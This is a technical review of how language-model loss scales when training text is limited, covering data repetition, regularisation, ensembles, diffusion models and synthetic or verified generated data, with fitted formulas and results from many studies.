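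L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

This law counts repeated tokens in full in the data term, but each repeat adds an overfitting penalty proportional to the number of parameters per unique token. With one new constant, P, the law explains 95% of the variation in loss among the 81 runs with more than one epoch, while the 2023 formula for effective data, refitted to the same runs, explains 58%. A version with four constants, in which the penalty grows as R^1.68, explains 99%.

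Adjusting R* could not have closed this gap. If a repeat is worth zero at worst, a model trained for many epochs can never end up worse than one trained for a single epoch on the same text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) made that comparison for 80 repeated runs, and 21 ended up worse than their single-epoch counterparts.

When the scaling law includes a penalty, each body of text has a lowest achievable loss, reached at a finite model size and number of epochs. For 100 million unique tokens, the four-constant version puts this minimum at about nine epochs and 160 million parameters. A compute-optimal run without repetition would need about 1.1 billion unique tokens and half the compute to reach the same loss. In this example, doubling the compute makes up for having 90% less text, but no amount of compute can make up for a larger cut. Matching the compute-optimal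 run therefore takes at least about 9% of its text, compared with 13% for an infinitely large model trained for one epoch under the same constants.

Lovelace and colleagues saw the effect directly. With 250 million unique tokens and ordinary settings, they trained the best model under their law for 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, and then the best for twice as many. Perplexity (e to the power of the loss) rose slightly, from 22.9 to 23.1.

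The number of useful epochs differs widely between laboratories. On 100 million tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues found 59 epochs best for a model with 146 million parameters, whereas Lovelace and colleagues' law gives about nine for a model of nearly the same size. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted their simplest law to Muennighoff and colleagues' 2023 runs, P was an eighth of its value in their own runs. The two groups used different architectures, training text and training settings, and nobody has separated the effects. Settings clearly matter, since stronger regularisation, which discourages overfitting, cut P by about 70% in Lovelace and colleagues' models.

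The two groups also disagree about how to use extra compute when text is fixed. Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that more of it should go into epochs than into parameters. They applied this to Galactica, a scientific model with 120 billion parameters that its developers had trained for 4.25 epochs on 106 billion tokens. By their law, a model a third the size trained for almost 13 epochs would have been better. Lovelace and colleagues concluded that beyond a certain budget, developers should instead train larger models for fewer epochs.

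Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants of the underlying Chinchilla formula. The 2023 law took these from DeepMind's runs, and they explain only 71% of the variation in Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch runs. Constants refitted to those runs explain 99%. The discount had mostly compensated for the original constants' poor fit. With the refitted constants, the 5.3 for model size rises to about 3,300, which amounts to no discount, and the advice reverses.

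That removes the main reason for believing the 10.2% floor in the table, but it does not establish the 0.8% floor, which still assumes that repeats do no harm. It also does not fully settle how to spend the compute. Muennighoff and colleagues had tested their advice in a run of 9.3 × 10²¹ operations, about 300 times the largest budget in Lovelace and colleagues' tests. Their model had 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla formula suggested and achieved a lower loss.

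### Why larger models get less from repetition

Chai and Xiong set out to measure the value of repeated tokens without relying on a fitted law. They trained models of five sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, on 5 to 300 tokens per parameter and for 1 to 16 epochs. For every repeated run they trained a matching model on the same number of new tokens. The extra loss from repetition turned out to depend almost entirely on one quantity:

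z = R × N/U, and extra loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07

The loss here is in bits per byte of text, and the total in such runs is often around 1. The quantity z is the same as in Lovelace and colleagues' simplest penalty. For a model trained for four epochs at 20 tokens per parameter, z is about 0.6 and the extra loss is about 0.01, which agrees with the 2023 finding that training for four epochs adds little loss.

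To find the value of a repeated token, Chai and Xiong looked up how much new text would have given the same loss. Tokens in a second epoch were worth 0.87 to 1.02 of new ones. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a new one after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

epochs. This is four or five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter or fewer, and about ten at 300.

Commercial models are nearer the upper end of that range, or beyond it. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) surveys 257 models whose developers state both model size and training tokens. The median is 210 tokens per parameter among ordinary models with 10 to 100 billion parameters, and 1,040 among those with 1 to 10 billion. If Chai and Xiong's formula holds at such sizes, a model trained on 210 tokens per parameter could go through its text about ten times before the average repeat lost half its value.

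That number should not be used in a forecast where compute grows but text does not, because z rises as models get larger on the same text. Chai and Xiong also tested this case, by training models of eight sizes on the same billion tokens. The loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters, 8 for 252 million, 6 for 511 million, and 4 for 1 and 2 billion. When they instead gave larger models proportionally more unique text, the best number of epochs stayed near four at every size.

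This explains why researchers disagree about whether repetition harms larger models more, since their experiments held different things fixed. It also matters for growth, because doubling the unique text raises the amount of compute a developer can usefully apply by a factor of nearly four. Chai and Xiong's fitted law puts the lowest loss at 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations with half a billion unique tokens and at 9.9 × 10¹⁸ with a billion, and the same rule holds without repetition.

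So repeating data allows a one-time increase in useful compute but does not change the long-run need for text. In these fits, the increase is about 40-fold relative to a compute-optimal run of one epoch on the same text. If compute grew by a factor of 4 a year, it would use up that increase in less than three years. The 40-fold figure comes from small models trained without weight decay, a common form of regularisation, and better settings would raise it.

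*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* estimates the value of repeated and paraphrased tokens by fitting a law to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. It finds that this value falls as tokens per parameter rise, whereas Chai and Xiong find that it rises. They suspect the other paper's method, because inferring the value from a fitted law magnifies small errors in the fit, and they found no consistent trend when they applied the method to their own runs. Chai and Xiong's direct comparison with new text is the stronger evidence, but the two sets of models also used different regularisation, which could account for part of the conflict.

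The effect of repeating data depends on the type of data and the order of repetition, as well as on the numbers of tokens and parameters. Chai and Xiong found that repetition works less well for code than for prose. With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, training for 12 epochs gave better results than training for one on web text, but worse results on code. Repeating each portion of the text several times in a row, instead of returning to it once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

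### What counts as a repeat

*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the amount of unique text in a dataset depends on the model. The paper compares how a document and its translation would each change a model's parameters in training. In weak models the two changes had little in common, because they depended mostly on the language and other surface features. In more capable models they were much more alike. A translation may therefore be close to a repeat for a large model even when it is new text for a small one.

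Near-duplicates also become more common as collections grow. Kazdan and colleagues compared documents in a collection of about 190 million web pages after exact copies had been removed. As the sample grew, the typical distance from a document to its nearest neighbour shrank at a steady rate up to about a million documents, and much faster beyond ten million.

To estimate the damage, they trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random, with repeats, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. They compared the losses with those of models trained on almost entirely new text, and fitted

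percentage increase in loss ∝ C^β × K^(−γ)

where K is the number of different documents and β and γ are positive constants. The formula predicted losses with an average error of 0.8%. Small models trained on small pools showed almost no damage, but the damage grew rapidly with scale. A developer who tested a limited dataset on small models would therefore expect too much from a large one.

Kazdan and colleagues used exact copies in these training runs, as a worst case. They showed that capable models process translations more like repeats than weaker models do, and that exact repeats hurt larger models more. No one has measured how much translations and paraphrases raise a large model's loss. If the effect is substantial, estimates of the stock of text in tokens overstate what future models can learn from it.

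### Scarce text in a larger mixture

Developers often have plenty of general text but too little of one kind, such as mathematics or a less common language. They can repeat the scarce text while the rest of the data stays new. Sedova and colleagues at Apple studied this in more than 2,000 training runs, using models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. In their main experiments, they mixed 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German with unlimited English and measured the loss on German. The best number of passes over the German text reached 15 to 20, far more than the four that developers often treat as a limit.

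Their law applies the 2023 formula to the scarce text only:

effective data = (1 − h) × D + τ × T

where h is the share of training tokens that come from the scarce text, T is the effective data from that text after discounting repeats, and τ is the value of one of its tokens relative to a general one. The general text never loses value, because the developer never repeats it. Fitted to the first half of training, a version for a single model size predicted the German losses in the second half well, explaining 95% of the (weighted) variation. A version for all sizes, fitted to the smaller models, explained only 65% for the largest.

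Larger models overfitted the German text after fewer passes, as in Chai and Xiong's experiments with a fixed amount of text. But they reached a lower loss than smaller models before overfitting.

Repeating part of a dataset can also make a model worse. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) took 10% of the training tokens from a small pool of repeated documents and the rest from new ones. The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats, about 1,400 for a model with 34 million parameters and about 155 for one with 344 million. At about 155 repeats, the larger model did only as well as a model trained on new text with 67% of the compute.

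These results are compatible with the German ones because the two groups measured different things. Chudnovsky and colleagues measured the loss on general text. The repeated documents were no more helpful for this than any others, so each repeat displaced equally useful new text. In the German experiments, the repeated text was the only source of what the researchers wanted the model to learn. Chudnovsky and colleagues' worst cases also involved many more repeats.

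A limit of 15 to 20 passes therefore applies when one kind of text is scarce. It is weak evidence about a shortage of text in general, because it depends on a steady supply of new material. Even for a single kind of text, more material can be better than more passes. When Sedova and colleagues selected web pages by quality, the top 1% contained 26 million tokens. After 30 billion tokens of training, the best mixture with those pages had a loss of 2.80, compared with 2.33 for the best mixture with pages from the next 9%.

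## How much data can unlimited compute replace?

In the best-known experiment, unlimited compute reduced the text needed to reach a given loss by a factor of about five. Researchers have since reported larger savings, measured from a different baseline, but all their methods still need text. They have tested most of these methods on 100 million to 1.6 billion tokens, while the largest models train on trillions.

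### Comparing recipes by their limits

Kim and colleagues at Stanford University asked how low the loss on other web text could go if they trained on only 200 million tokens of web text but had unlimited compute. Researchers usually compare training recipes at equal compute, but the recipe that is best at a small budget may soon stop improving, while one that starts out worse may keep improving. An equal-compute comparison therefore doesn't suit a developer with plenty of compute and little text. Kim and colleagues instead ran each recipe at several sizes, fitted a curve to the losses, and compared the values the curves approach as compute grows without limit.

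They began with the standard recipe of repeating the text and enlarging the model, which lowers the loss only up to a certain size. With the best number of epochs for each model, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss was 3.75.

The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter then stays large only if training on the text keeps enlarging it, which makes accidental details harder to memorise. Developers commonly set weight decay to 0.1, following OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Kim and colleagues found that the best value was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2, about 30 times the usual, for their two largest. They had to tune weight decay, the number of epochs and the learning rate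 (the size of each adjustment) together, and separately for each model size. When they used the smallest model's weight decay for all sizes, larger models again sometimes performed worse than smaller ones.

With the right settings, the loss fell with every increase in model size and closely followed

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions of parameters. Because the exponent is close to 1, doubling the model halves the distance to the limit of 3.43. By this formula, the model with 1.4 billion parameters was already within 0.04 of the limit, so a larger single model could achieve little more.

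Another way to use compute is to train several models separately and combine their predictions, which is called an ensemble. Kim and colleagues trained copies of a model that differed only in their random starting parameters and in the order of the text. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size. As the number of models grew, the loss approached 3.34. One theory is that text often contains several clues to the next token, and each model learns only some of them.

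A large ensemble needs different settings from a single model. With twice as many epochs and half the weight decay, each member overfits more, but the ensemble's limiting loss falls to 3.27. In Kim and colleagues' "joint recipe", both the number of members and the size of each grow without limit, and the loss approaches 3.17.

| Recipe | Lowest loss, or limit | Data saving at the limit | Data saving in the best actual run |
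|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| One model, strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 | | |
| Joint recipe | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

### A finite saving at infinite compute

To convert these losses into data savings, Kim and colleagues also trained the standard recipe on 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, then worked out how much text that recipe would need to match each of the others. To reach a loss of 3.17, it would need 5.17 times as much text, or about a billion tokens. The standard recipe also has unlimited compute in this comparison but can't make use of it.

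The figure of 5.17 describes the far end of the isoquant for a loss of 3.17. As compute goes to infinity, the data needed to reach this loss fall toward a minimum of 200 million tokens with the joint recipe and about a billion with the standard recipe. The better recipe lowers the minimum by a factor of about five, but the minimum is still well above zero, so data remain essential. Halving the text to 100 million tokens would raise the lowest attainable loss to about 3.4, according to Kim and colleagues' fitted curves. We should expect a minimum under any recipe, because no amount of compute can recover facts that the text neither states nor implies.

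*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* distinguishes training runs limited by compute, by data and by model size. Kim and colleagues' limits apply only when data is the constraint, so they don't show how much compute it takes to approach them. The best ensemble they actually trained allows a rough estimate. It had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each and reduced the text needed by a factor of 3.75. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, it took 23 to 47 times as much compute as the best standard run on the same text, depending on whether each model made 8 or 16 passes. The standard recipe would need at least 3.75 times its original compute to train on 3.75 times as much text, so the ensemble used almost three quarters less text for at most about 12 times the compute of that larger run.

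Kim and colleagues advise readers to treat all the limits as rough estimates. They fitted the single-model curve, which has three constants, to only four model sizes. The joint limit requires extrapolating twice, first to infinitely many members at each size and then to infinitely large members. When they repeated the single-model experiment with different random seeds, its limit moved by at most 0.02, but they did not run this check for the joint limit.

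### Smaller models and mathematical text

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues reduced this compute by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a better one. They generated text with an ensemble of eight models, then trained a single model, the size of one member, on nine parts generated text to one part original text. The small model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size. It kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and needed an eighth of the compute to run. So a developer can use the extra compute once, during training, instead of every time someone uses the model.

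Kim and colleagues also tested their methods on Llama 3.2 3B, a Meta model with 3 billion parameters that had already been trained on a large amount of text. They continued its training on mathematical web pages. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens of this text averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks. A single model trained in the ordinary way on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Kim and colleagues put the data saving at 17.5 times.

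This saving is larger than the one for general text, but not all of it comes from extra compute. With 4 billion tokens and ordinary settings, the average was 30.6%. Updating the parameters after smaller batches of text raised it to 34.5% without extra compute, but the model trained on 73 billion tokens was trained without this change. Repeating the text raised the average to 35.8%, and ensembling accounted for the rest of the gain. The experiment also added just one kind of text to an already trained model, so it does not show that a developer could train the whole model on a seventeenth of its data.

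### Larger savings since 2025

Lovelace and colleagues found that doubling the compute on a fixed body of text made the best model under their law slightly worse. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) attribute this to using the same settings at every scale and training only one model. They found that such a recipe, trained on 100 million tokens, reaches its lowest loss, 3.35, at about 10¹⁹ operations.

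To correct the settings, Baron and colleagues searched for the best weight decay and learning rate at 110 combinations of model size, text and epochs. They found that

best weight decay ∝ N^0.40 × (number of epochs)^0.66 ÷ U^0.87

Doubling the number of epochs therefore requires about 1.6 times as much weight decay, and doubling the model's size requires about 1.3 times as much. With this rule and ensembles, the loss was 3.27 at 10¹⁹ operations and just under 3.20 at 10²⁰, and it kept falling as compute grew. The researchers fitted their rules to small runs and confirmed them at up to 12 times the compute. So ensembles are worth the extra compute at ordinary budgets, not only when compute is unlimited, although the tenfold increase from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ operations lowered the loss by only about 0.07.

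Xu and colleagues combined strong weight decay with another form of regularisation. Their model reads each passage twice, once intact and once with up to half of the tokens hidden at random, and predicts the next token both times. Hiding tokens makes it harder to recognise a passage by its incidental details. The method lowered the loss at every size they tested, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the gain grew from 0.006 to about 0.03. They estimate that this equals the gain from training on about 1.3 times as much unique text, but the estimate depends on the scaling law used to convert loss into data. At 200 million tokens, the four laws they tried give values from 1.06 to 1.47.

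Xu and colleagues prefer a law they call SoftQ:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

Here the loss is the lowest attainable with any number of epochs. SoftQ has the same shape as the coupled formula that Videau and colleagues proposed, because Xu and colleagues also found that extra text helped large models more. When Xu and colleagues fitted the laws to runs on up to 300 million tokens and predicted the losses at 400 million, the typical error was 0.006 for SoftQ and 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula. SoftQ also implies that substitution is harder. The σ between model size and unique data is 0.56 to 0.59 when SoftQ is fitted to Xu and colleagues' runs and 0.41 to 0.52 when it is fitted to Kim and colleagues' runs, compared with 0.76 under the original Chinchilla constants.

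A larger saving comes from Slowrun, a challenge in which entrants train on 100 million tokens with no limit on compute. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) builds an ensemble of many models from a single long training run. It raises the learning rate at the start of every second epoch, lowers it again, and saves a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. From an early point in the run, each new copy also learns to imitate the one before it. The method then uses a small extra sample of text to decide how much weight to give each copy's predictions.

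With a model of 1.8 billion parameters and 960 epochs in total, Mandal and colleagues reached a loss that the challenge's baseline recipe would need about 12.9 times as much text to match. This saving is not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 5.17, because the baselines differ. Returns also diminished, as almost four times the compute raised the saving only from about 12-fold at 256 epochs to 12.9-fold at 960. An ordinary ensemble of eight models with strong regularisation had achieved a saving of about 10-fold at 256 epochs.

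Gains from different methods do not always add up. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a follow-up to Kim and colleagues' study, found that paraphrased text lowered the limit for ensembles by at least another 0.12. Distilling a model into a copy of the same size helps a single model but did not lower the limit for ensembles.

### Diffusion language models

Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion language model instead learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Because different tokens are hidden on each pass, the same text gives the model new predictions to learn from, and the model can train on it far more times before overfitting.

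Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, found that autoregressive models do better near the compute-optimal point, but diffusion models overtake them when the data is repeated enough times. In a single pass, diffusion models need more text. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, estimate that diffusion models need 2 to 5 times as much as autoregressive models with the same compute. For a model with 10 billion parameters, they estimate that the compute-optimal amount is 825 billion tokens for diffusion and 205 billion for an autoregressive model.

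Ni and colleagues also fitted a law for repeated text to more than 20,000 training runs. The number of epochs before overfitting begins is roughly proportional to U^0.39/N^0.55, so overfitting starts later with more text and earlier with a larger model. By their law, a model with 10 billion parameters could make about 1,100 passes over a trillion tokens before its loss rose. The next table gives the combinations with the lowest predicted loss.

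| Unique tokens | Parameters | Epochs | Compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 222 million | 569 | 7.6 × 10²⁰ |
| 100 billion | 1.6 billion | 1,151 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 trillion | 3.7 billion | 1,842 | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 trillion | 8.7 billion | 2,947 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |

For a trillion tokens, this is about 140 times the compute of one compute-optimal autoregressive pass at 20 tokens per parameter. The table also implies a limit on how much compute is useful for a given amount of text, so compute cannot fully replace data for diffusion models either. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because Ni and colleagues caution that they have no strict theoretical justification for the formula and that it tends to recommend too many epochs and too small a model.

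Researchers disagree about whether diffusion itself causes the advantage. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) attribute it mainly to randomly hiding tokens. They found that autoregressive models with suitable regularisation do as well as diffusion models or better. Xu and colleagues tested this on 100 million tokens by giving both kinds of model the strong weight decay that suits autoregressive ones.

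| Parameters | Autoregressive, usual weight decay | Diffusion, usual weight decay | Autoregressive, strong weight decay | Diffusion, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 3.95 | 3.65 | 3.47 | 3.58 |
| 257 million | 3.88 | 3.60 | 3.42 | 3.48 |
| 664 million | 3.82 | 3.68 | 3.37 | 3.39 |

Diffusion models have the lower loss at every size with the usual weight decay, but autoregressive models are slightly ahead with strong weight decay. They also need only 16 to 32 epochs, compared with 500 to 800 in the diffusion runs. Most of diffusion's original advantage therefore came from weak regularisation of the autoregressive models. The comparison still doesn't rule out a small advantage for diffusion, because the reported loss for a diffusion model is an upper bound on its true loss, Xu and colleagues did not tune its other settings, and the gap narrows as the models grow.

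### From millions of tokens to trillions

Kim and colleagues repeated their procedure on 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The joint recipe cut the data needed by a factor of more than five each time. They then fitted a curve to how each recipe's lowest loss falls as text is added. The exponents were between 0.23 and 0.24, and the curves level off at losses between 1.89 and 1.96. If all three recipes had exactly the same exponent and final loss, the saving would be the same at every scale.

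These curves are too imprecise to establish a five-fold saving at trillions of tokens. At 16 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3.1-405B's training set, the joint recipe's curve is only about 0.09 above its final loss, and the three curves' final losses differ by up to 0.07. A difference of 0.07 hardly matters at 200 million tokens, but at 16 trillion it could eliminate the saving or make it hundreds of times larger.

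Xu and colleagues' fits show the same problem. They give the loss of an infinitely large model, with U in billions of tokens, as

- 2.11 + 0.54/U^0.292 under the Chinchilla formula
- 0.31 + 2.25/U^0.125 under SoftQ

At 400 million tokens, the largest amount tested, the two predicted losses differ by only 0.015. At 16 trillion tokens they are 2.14 and 0.98, which correspond to typical probabilities of 12% and 38% for the right token. SoftQ predicts better within the tested range, but its estimate of E, the loss that would remain with unlimited text, is unstable. The estimate is 0.31 in Xu and colleagues' runs and 2.44 in Kim and colleagues', although both groups used web text from the same collection.

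Some of the findings have support at larger scales. Muennighoff and colleagues tested four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens, and Kim and colleagues' experiment with mathematical text used 4 billion. Ni and colleagues trained diffusion models on up to 260 billion tokens, but for only one pass. The largest test in these studies of strong weight decay and ensembles in models trained from scratch used 1.6 billion tokens, a ten-thousandth of Llama's training set.

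Using the joint recipe on trillions of tokens would also take an enormous amount of compute. Kim and colleagues found that the best weight decay and number of epochs stay about the same when model size and text grow in proportion, which suggests that their best ensemble could be scaled up the same way. For 16 trillion tokens, this would mean training five models with 112 trillion parameters each. That would take 4 to 9 × 10²⁹ operations, more than 10,000 times the compute used for Llama 3.1-405B. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, an increase of that size would take about six years. Training a single model of that size with strong weight decay would take more than 2,000 times Llama's compute, and at 200 million tokens this method reduced the data needed about twofold.

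## Can compute produce new training data?

Developers can use compute to generate new training text, which replaces some human-written text. When a model only rewrites existing documents, the measured gains level off. In mathematics and programming, however, a computer can check the model's answers, which adds information that no document contained.

### How the cost of generated data could behave

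Suppose developers use each token once, and write the useful training data as

D = H + g(C_s)

H is the stock of human text, held fixed here although economic activity adds to it. C_s is the compute spent on generating text, and g(C_s) is the amount of human text equal in value to the generated text. Total compute is now C = 6ND + C_s.

Start with a constant cost of κ operations per useful token. Let T(D) be the training compute needed to reach a given loss with D tokens. The total is

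C = T(D) + κ × (D − H)

The developer chooses the D that minimizes this, and the choice does not depend on H, so each lost human token adds exactly κ operations. The isoquant between compute and human text is therefore a straight line, σ is infinite, and a finite amount of compute can replace all the human text. This is true however low the elasticity between model size and data is, because compute is now the only scarce input and the developer no longer has to train on less data.

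*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) counts two operations per generator parameter to read each source token and two to write each token of the new version. If the generator and the model in training each have N parameters, a generated token takes 4N operations to make and 6N to train on, or 10N in total, compared with 6N for a human token. If a generated token is worth only half a human token, matching one human token takes 20N. Running out of human text would then multiply the compute needed by at most 3.3, and later progress would continue at the old pace.

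The compute needed to generate each token might instead rise as more are generated, as in g = b × C_s^γ with γ between 0 and 1. There is no floor in this case, but the pace of progress depends on whether γ is above ½. With equal exponents in the Chinchilla law, the ideal amount of data grows as √C, and so does the compute needed to train on each token, because models get larger. If γ is above ½, the compute needed to generate a token falls relative to the compute needed to train on it, and generation takes a shrinking share of the total. If γ is below ½, generation takes a growing share, and the reducible loss falls as C^(−βγ) instead of C^(−β/2). With β = 0.35, halving the reducible loss takes about 52 times the compute when data are plentiful, but about 2,800 times when γ is ¼.

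Finally, g may have an upper limit. If generation can add at most m useful tokens per human token, D cannot exceed (1 + m) × H, so there is again a minimum amount of human data below which no amount of compute is enough. With exponents of 0.35, that minimum is 13.8% of the optimal data without generated data, and an m of 4 lowers it to 2.8%.

### What a generated token is worth

The results in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* give a rough exchange rate between generated and human text. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rewrote each of 164,000 web documents 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. The originals contained 200 million tokens and the rewrites about 3.7 billion. Adding the rewrites lowered the loss of a 300-million-parameter model from 3.55 to 3.41, the same improvement as having 1.48 times as much human text. The 3.7 billion generated tokens therefore replaced about 96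 million additional human tokens, or about 39 for 1. This gain came on top of those from repeating the data and using strong weight decay. Generating the rewrites took roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, about as many as training the 300-million-parameter model on the original text for 165 passes.

The loss had almost stopped falling by 32 rewrites per document. A second method, having the generator insert short explanations between the parts of each document, worked better and showed less sign of levelling off. About 2.2 billion tokens generated this way replaced 160 million human ones, a ratio of about 14 to 1.

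Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, report much better rates. They used reinforcement learning to train a generator, rewarding it for text that was well written, faithful to its source, and about things the model in training had not yet learned. They measured how much new text would give the same average score on nine benchmarks.

| Model size | Human text (tokens) | Worth with repetition only | Worth with generated text | Multiple of the human text |
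|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion | 43 |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion | 26 |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion | 18 |

Part of this success depends on the choice of benchmarks. The generator turned much of the text into questions and answers, the format of most of the tests. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 47.3% on a test of common-sense questions, against 41.7% for a model trained on 70 billion tokens of new text. On HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, it scored 53.9%, against 56.5% for the other model. The multiples would probably be smaller if based on loss on ordinary text.

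The highest rate comes from *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), a study that trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. With large data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone with a fifth to a tenth as many tokens. Taken literally, this result means each rephrased token replaced 13 to 28 web tokens.

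A range from 1/39 to 28 is too wide to describe one exchange rate. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web text, so their generator also cleaned up bad writing, and they tested the models partly on Wikipedia articles. Their fitted curves for web text also level off at a higher loss than those for the mixture. Once the mixture's loss falls below that level, no amount of web text could match it, and the exchange rate would be infinite. Generated text can also have a negative value. In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), small language models that first trained on poor synthetic text ended up worse than models trained on the real text alone.

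### Evidence for a ceiling

The compute needed to generate text does not seem to be the main obstacle. Kang and colleagues found that text from a generator with 8 billion parameters was better than text from one with 3 billion, but that 70 billion brought no further gain. If a small generator is good enough, its share of the compute becomes minor as the trained models grow. In Roberts and colleagues' largest run, a model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote 32% of the training text for one with 22 billion, and by their accounting this took less than 2% of the compute.

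The amount of useful text that rewriting can add is a more serious limit. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* contains a fitted law for this ceiling:

m = K × (H/N)^ρ × N^s

For paraphrases, ρ is −1.52 and s is −1.30. The next table gives the ceilings that the law implies at 20 human tokens per parameter. The largest model in the experiments had 600 million parameters, so the last row is an extrapolation.

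| Model size | Useful tokens added per human token, paraphrasing | The same, repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 35 | 14 |
| 100 million | 7 | 8 |
| 600 million | 0.7 | 4 |
| 7 billion | 0.03 | 1.5 |

In this table, paraphrasing is nearly useless for large models, but the amount of human text also grows with model size. If the text stays fixed, the same exponents imply that the ceiling for paraphrases rises slowly with model size, as N^0.22. This fits the experiments with Llama's rewrites, where a model five times as large gained more from the generated text. The exact ceilings are doubtful because, for the smallest models, the law implausibly implies that adding human text would reduce the total useful data.

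Roberts and colleagues dispute the projection for large models. Their 22-billion-parameter model had an average loss of 0.983 bits per byte with 32% rewritten text and 1.061 with none. However, human text was plentiful in this comparison, and the rewriter had itself been trained on 11 trillion tokens, including much better code than the web pages contained. A third of the average gain came from just one of the 16 test sources, a set of program code, and there was no gain on the web pages in C4. The run shows that a rewriter can pass on what it learned elsewhere, but not that rewriting can get more out of a fixed body of text.

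Their second experiment is closer to the situation of a developer who has run out of text. They limited human text to 5 billion tokens and trained each rewriter on that text, at the same size as the final model. They still had some outside help. A stronger model rewrote 1,000 documents to teach the rewriter to follow instructions, and a language model acted as judge when they chose which saved version of the rewriter to use. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture beat the best run on human text alone. Yu and Xiong got a similar result when a 400-million-parameter model generated its own extra text. That text was worth 4.8 times as much as repetition, compared with 5.2 times with an outside generator, though outside models still judged its quality and faithfulness. So the gains do not come only from copying a stronger model, but neither experiment removes the ceiling.

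### Why the best mixture is rarely all synthetic

Generated text can improve a model even when human text is unlimited. Roberts and colleagues found that, with unlimited human text, the best share of rewrites for general web text rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to 32% at 10²². Kang and colleagues found a best share of about 30% for high-quality rephrasing, and rephrased text alone was no better than web text. The two kinds of text evidently teach partly different things, so a model does best with some of each. The formula D = H + g(C_s) doesn't capture this difference. In it, a useful generated token is equivalent to a human one, so a developer with plenty of free human text would never pay to generate more.

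The best share of synthetic text is higher when human text is scarce. For Roberts and colleagues' model with 3 billion parameters and 5 billion human tokens, it rose from 13% to 71% as the compute budget grew from enough for 3 passes over the human text to enough for 24. One explanation, from *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), is that human text is better and worth repeating more, but as repetition becomes less useful, synthetic text gives the model something new to learn. In related experiments in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the best amount of synthetic text, out of about a trillion tokens in total, was 125 billion for a model with 3 billion parameters and 250 billion for one with 6 billion. The best amount for the larger model may be higher, since 250 billion was the most tested.

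The additive formula therefore understates the value of the first generated tokens and overstates how well the last ones replace human text. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas expect synthetic text to fall short most on rare cases and new subjects, which are hard to cover by rewriting existing text.

### Answers that a computer can check

Rewriting a document can bring out what it implies, but it cannot add facts that neither the document nor the generator contains. Checking a model's output can add such facts. For example, if a model writes a program and a computer runs it, the result is new information, even if nobody has written such a program before. A developer can have a model attempt many problems, keep the attempts that pass the check, and train the model on them.

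Suppose a fraction p of the attempts are correct, and each takes a operations to write and v to check. A correct attempt then costs

(a + v) / p

The model learns little from problems it always solves, so the useful problems have a lower p and take more compute to solve. But as the model improves, p rises on harder problems, so the next round takes less compute. This could keep g from levelling off for as long as there are suitable new problems to attempt.

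The checker has to be very reliable. If 1% of attempts are correct and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the incorrect ones, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. A program that verifies formal proofs step by step makes almost no such mistakes. Software tests are less reliable, since a faulty program may pass them all.

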